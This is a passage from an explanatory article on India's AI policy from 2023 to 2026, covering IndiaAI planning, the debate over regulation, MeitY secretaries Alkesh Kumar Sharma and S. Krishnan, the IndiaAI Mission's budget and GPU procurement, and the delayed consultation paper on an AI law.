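The data plans continued the unfinished policy of 2022. Ministries would keep control of their own data, and a single platform would let users find and link it. Each ministry would have a data unit, and a National Data Management Office with a chief executive and six divisions would set common standards. The experts wanted the office to work "like a regulator in several respects" but did not want to create it by an Act of Parliament. Such an office seems unlikely to be able to make a reluctant ministry share data unless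 the Cabinet backed it.

On skills, the groups proposed an AI curriculum from school to postgraduate level that included ethics. They also suggested that institutions retrain their teachers in AI at least every two years, and recommended research fellowships and grants for weaker colleges. Other groups worked on subsidies for companies designing AI chips and on funding for start-ups, in the hope of producing "the next 100 AI unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion).

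Each of the three centres would be a non-profit company based at one university, with at least four partner institutions. Universities would first submit a concept of no more than five pages, and those with the better concepts would then submit a detailed proposal. The government would pay for five years. Each centre would have to cover half its costs within three years and all its costs within five, from sources such as training, consulting and products.

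This last condition is hard to reconcile with the centres' first task, foundational research. Such research seldom earns money within five years, and a centre under pressure to support itself would have an incentive to do consulting instead.

None of the seven groups was devoted to AI safety or regulation. The report's overview includes proposals to vet AI developers, to prevent data leaks and misuse, and to write guidelines on privacy and ethics. But the experts were mainly concerned that India had too little AI, and they designed the programme to produce more.

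### Whether to regulate AI, April to July 2023

On 5 April 2023, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". He acknowledged problems of bias, privacy violations, a lack of transparency and unclear responsibility for harm, according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth*. In response to these problems, he pointed to voluntary standards and to papers on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

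Two days earlier, three well-known figures had published an open letter about much larger dangers. They were Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of NITI Aayog; Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho; and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. They accepted that India needed AI but warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and millions of lost jobs. They wanted India to regulate AI development and keep the technology open so nobody could monopolise it, according to Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It*.

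Telematics Wire's *India* (2023) presents Vaishnaw's statement as a response to this letter. That is unlikely, because members of Parliament must submit such questions at least fifteen days in advance. The ministry was answering an earlier question, and Vaishnaw's list of risks came from the 2018 national strategy, which predates the systems that worried the letter's signatories.

The case for Vaishnaw's position was mostly economic. The Morung Express reported in *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* that MeitY expected AI to help entrepreneurs and business. Experts cited by Analytics India Magazine feared that heavy bureaucracy would stifle young companies in a field changing very fast. This worry is reasonable when applied to detailed rules for every AI product, but it is less persuasive against rules that cover only the most powerful systems, which few Indian start-ups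 could build.

On 9 June Chandrasekhar took a quite different tone, saying that the government would regulate AI to protect "digital citizens" and that systems which did not limit harm to users would "not be allowed to operate in India", according to Deccan Herald. He saw little threat to jobs because AI could not reason or use logic, a judgement that soon became outdated. He had also recently rejected OpenAI head Sam Altman's suggestion of a single global regulator. This fits his Tokyo speech, in which he had asked for common guidelines rather than a common authority.

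In July Chandrasekhar told IANS that the government would regulate "user harm" and build guardrails against it, but would not regulate the uses of AI. This explanation makes the April and June statements compatible. The government would not restrict the AI industry as such or pass a law just for AI, but it would hold companies responsible if their products hurt people.

The April reply was still misleading in one respect, because the ministry was already considering a law that would regulate some AI, even if AI was not its main subject. On 9 March, Chandrasekhar had presented plans for a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, including rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The bill had not reached Parliament when Sharma retired.

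At the time, existing rules governed "user harm" from AI. In December 2023, Chandrasekhar listed them for Parliament in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Problems arising by the use of AI* (2023): the new data protection Act, the Information Technology Act and the IT Rules. These laws can deal with a leak of personal data or a platform that leaves a fake video online. They fit chatbots less well, because the IT Rules cover platforms that carry other people's material, while a chatbot writes its own.

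The approach also leaves out harm to people who are not users. Someone who loses a job to AI may never have used it, and a law that acts after users complain would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The signatories of the April letter feared both job losses and catastrophe. In *AI Governance in India*, Pranjal Sharma and colleagues (2023) later made a more moderate case for guardrails and human involvement alongside innovation.

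### Sharma's own statements on AI

Alkesh Kumar Sharma's known remarks on AI are few and brief. The main ones come from a seminar on "Responsible AI" at the national audit office in New Delhi on 22 February 2023. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Using AI CAG to go beyond limitations of traditional audit processes* (2023), he said that India had the third largest and fastest growing "AI ecosystem" in the world and that AI had a crucial role in making public services accountable and transparent. He also talked about evidence-based policy and support for start-ups.

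It is unclear what he was measuring. The IndiaAI experts, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, put India first for the spread of AI skills but fifth for private investment and for the number of newly funded AI companies. Indian officials often call the country's whole start-up sector the world's third largest, so Sharma or the press office may have confused the two.

Others at the seminar talked about risk. Murmu warned of biased algorithms and threats to privacy, and Microsoft India's chief technology officer, Rohini Srivathsa, called for risk-based regulation. The auditors' press release paraphrases Sharma's speech in three sentences and mentions only benefits, though he may have discussed risks that they left out.

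Elsewhere, as in his December 2022 address and his article on digital skills, Sharma mentioned AI only in passing. None of these remarks concerns severe risks, such as AI systems that escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties. He also made no known statement on whether India should regulate AI. Vaishnaw gave the ministry's position in April 2023, and "user harm" was Chandrasekhar's phrase. ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* reported that another official, Abhishek Singh, repeated the phrase at a conference in Delhi in December 2023, three months after Sharma retired.

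## The handover to S. Krishnan and what became of the AI plans

Sharma left MeitY because he had reached retirement age. IAS officers retire on the last day of the month in which they turn 60, and he turned 60 on 12 August. The Department of Personnel and Training (2023) named S. Krishnan as his successor on 31 August, in an order that also filled 14 other senior posts. The order contains no sign that ministers wanted to remove Sharma.

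Krishnan was still in Tamil Nadu, so the highways Secretary, Anurag Jain, temporarily took charge of MeitY, according to Indian Masterminds' *IAS Anurag Jain Gets Additional Charge of Secretary* (2023). Krishnan took over on 11 September, according to *S Krishnan*, a profile by the chip industry association SEMI. The gap lasted eleven days, compared with nine weeks before Sharma's appointment.

Krishnan, a 1989-batch officer of the Tamil Nadu cadre, had run the state's industries department since November 2021. Businessworld reported that he had also worked at the International Monetary Fund and, from 2004 to 2007, as private secretary to the finance minister, P. Chidambaram.

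### Sharma since 2023

In April 2025 Sharma joined the Public Enterprises Selection Board, which advises the central government on senior management appointments in the companies it owns, according to UNI's *Former Kerala cadre IAS officer Alkesh Sharma made member of PESB*. His term began on 17 April and runs for three years or until he turns 65, whichever comes first (LatestLY, 2025). He turns 65 in August 2028, so the term should end in April 2028 unless the government ends it sooner. The job suits his experience running several state-owned companies but has little to do with AI.

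Sharma seems to have stopped taking part in the UN's internet panel while formally remaining a member. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Leadership Panel Meeting* (2024), the record of a meeting in Riyadh that February, lists who attended and who sent regrets, and he is the only one of the ten appointed members on neither list. He is also missing from both lists in the Forum's *IGF Leadership Panel Virtual Meeting* (2025), but this is weaker evidence because the vice-chair, Maria Ressa, is missing too.

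Sharma has made no known public statement on AI since he retired.

### GPAI joins the OECD

When Sharma left, India had a little over three months to prepare the summit at which it would become Lead Chair of GPAI. Ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023. In their declaration, they repeated GPAI's commitment to trustworthy AI, listed risks such as misinformation, job losses and threats to personal data, and made AI for agriculture a new priority. They also supported fairer access to the resources needed for AI research, which mattered to India. The declaration was not binding, as one would expect from GPAI's terms.

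The main event of India's year as chair was the members' agreement on 3 July 2024 to combine GPAI with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD had adopted principles for AI in 2019 and already hosted GPAI's secretariat. The 44 countries that belonged to either body would work together under the GPAI name. India is not in the OECD but takes part on equal terms.

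In the foreword to GPAI's report on the New Delhi meetings, Krishnan called this consensus a significant achievement. It ended some duplication and brought GPAI closer to what Chandrasekhar had asked for in Tokyo, since the OECD writes common principles, though voluntary ones. But it meant that India's turn in the lead was GPAI's last as a separate organisation. OECD countries that had never joined GPAI now had a say in it, so India's influence probably shrank a little.

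### The IndiaAI Mission

IndiaAI had expert groups but no large budget when Sharma retired. On 7 March 2024, five months after the experts' report came out, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with Rs 10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Almost all of it went to seven programmes:

| Programme | What it pays for | Budget (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Access to AI processors | 4,563.36 |
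| Innovation centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 |
| Start-up financing | Funding for AI companies | 1,942.50 |
| Skills | Courses, fellowships and AI labs | 882.94 |
| Applications | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 |
| Datasets platform | A single site for public data | 199.55 |
| Safe and trusted AI | Research and tools for responsible AI | 20.46 |

Most of this follows the 2023 report, including the priority on computing. The clearest addition is the programme for safe and trusted AI, though it got only 0.2 per cent of the money. In January 2025 Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute, which was to work through a network of universities and other institutions.

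The largest change was in how India would get its computing power. The experts had proposed five large sites. The government instead invited private data-centre companies to offer their processors and paid up to 40 per cent of the cost for approved users, such as start-ups and researchers. The scheme still had no processors to offer in May 2024, when, according to Lokmat Times' *Government is committed to create adequate capacities of AI technologies* (2024), Krishnan told an industry conference that the government was committed to building enough AI capacity.

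By early 2026 the Mission had about 38,000 GPUs, almost four times the Cabinet's original target of 10,000. The first round of bids included nearly 13,000 Nvidia H100s. At roughly one petaflop each, those would supply more than twice the total of 6,000 AI petaflops proposed in the experts' plan, which the Mission had inherited.

The comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is, because the processors sit in several companies' data centres, so nobody can train one model on all of them, and those "on offer" are not necessarily in use. In October 2026 Vaishnaw said the government would guarantee use of the processors for up to five years and had floated proposals for another 10,000, as Aryan reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). Companies usually want such a guarantee when they fear that expensive equipment will stand idle,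 so demand may have been less certain than the number of processors suggests. India was also looking into processors of its own design, mainly for running finished models.

The Mission also paid for large language models trained in India, which the country had lacked in 2023. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build one with subsidised processors. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

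The plans for data made less progress. AIKosh, the Mission's datasets platform, opened in March 2025 with around 300 datasets. It gave start-ups the single entry point that the 2022 draft policy and the experts had called for. But the Mission did not include the National Data Management Office that the experts had wanted, and the government had still not adopted the 2022 policy when AIKosh opened. AIKosh could share only what ministries chose to put on it, so the weakness that auditors had complained about in Sharma's time remained.

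### The three AI centres

The ministry had not named hosts for the AI centres of excellence when Sharma retired. The education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched them on 15 October 2024, twenty months after the budget speech that promised them. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences and IIT Delhi lead the health centre, IIT Ropar leads the agriculture centre, and IIT Kanpur leads the sustainable cities centre.

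The government set aside Rs 990 crore for the five years to 2027–28, or Rs 330 crore per centre if split equally. This is very close to the figure Chandrasekhar gave for IndiaAI in July 2023, and may well be the same money. If so, the centres had a budget before Sharma left but went more than a year without hosts.

MeitY's working group designed the centres, but the education ministry ended up running them, outside the IndiaAI Mission. Sridhar Vembu of Zoho co-chairs the committee that oversees them, so the government evidently did not hold the open letter of April 2023 against him.

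### From no AI law to a promised consultation

Krishnan inherited the policy of having no separate AI law, along with the unfinished Digital India Act. The Act had still not reached Parliament by mid-2026, and the ministry relied on older laws for most of that time.

The ministry's one attempt at a stricter approach lasted two weeks. In February 2024 the answer Google's chatbot Gemini gave to a question about whether Modi was a fascist angered ministers. On 1 March MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders protested, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to demand this. Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that dropped the permission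 requirement and asked platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

The advisory was a poor way to make policy. It would have given officials a veto over new products without specifying how to test them, and it came just before a general election. Chandrasekhar lost his race for Parliament that June and left the government, while Vaishnaw stayed on as minister.

MeitY returned to a lighter approach in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, drew up seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and concluded that existing laws could deal with most risks. It proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries, a database of AI incidents and a role for the Safety Institute in testing. The guidelines largely restated the position of April 2023, but gave the reasoning for it and added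 some institutions.

Meanwhile, the ministry kept amending the IT Rules, as it had under Sharma. In February 2026 it defined "synthetically generated" material for the first time and gave platforms three hours to remove deepfakes and other such content once a court or competent authority had flagged it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). That leaves platforms little time to check whether an order is justified. The rules deal with what AI systems produce and contain little about how companies build or test them.

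That month India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a much bigger event than the 2023 GPAI summit. Modi had announced it a year earlier in Paris, at the previous summit in the series. Krishnan told the news agency IANS that more than 250,000 people had registered and that heads of state from over 20 countries were taking part, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *India Has To Ride AI Wave To Build 'Viksit Bharat' By 2047*. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, which was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

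Krishnan's position shifted within months. At a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July 2026, he said that new rules under existing laws had been enough for India's first concerns about AI, but that "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He told reporters that officials could prepare a draft, but that he could not comment on when legislation would come out.

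Two weeks later he gave one reason for the change. The United States had been the loudest opponent of regulating AI, he said, and "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models" (the most advanced ones). He wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). The American example weakens the old argument that regulation would put Indian companies at a disadvantage, though it does not show that India needs a law.

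Krishnan was following his minister, who had raised the possibility of a new legal framework in June. Still, Krishnan discussed the merits of an AI law in public, which Sharma is not known to have done. Timing must explain part of the difference, since the subject was far more pressing in 2026 than in Sharma's last nine months as secretary, which were the first nine after ChatGPT appeared.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, as the basis for regulation. According to Aryan, it would cover safety and security, limits on harm, a "human-first" approach, inclusion and retraining. According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw called the safety of AI use "the most important point" and gave deepfakes as his main example of a danger. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical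 tools, and expected industry to be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks.

That last expectation resembles the voluntary standards of 2023, but Vaishnaw, who had seen no need for an AI law in April 2023, now wanted legislation to back it. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

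The 30 days ended on 7 November without a paper. A month later, the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That is a fair reason to revise a draft, but the models will keep changing, and the ministry only has to ask the right questions about them in a consultation paper.
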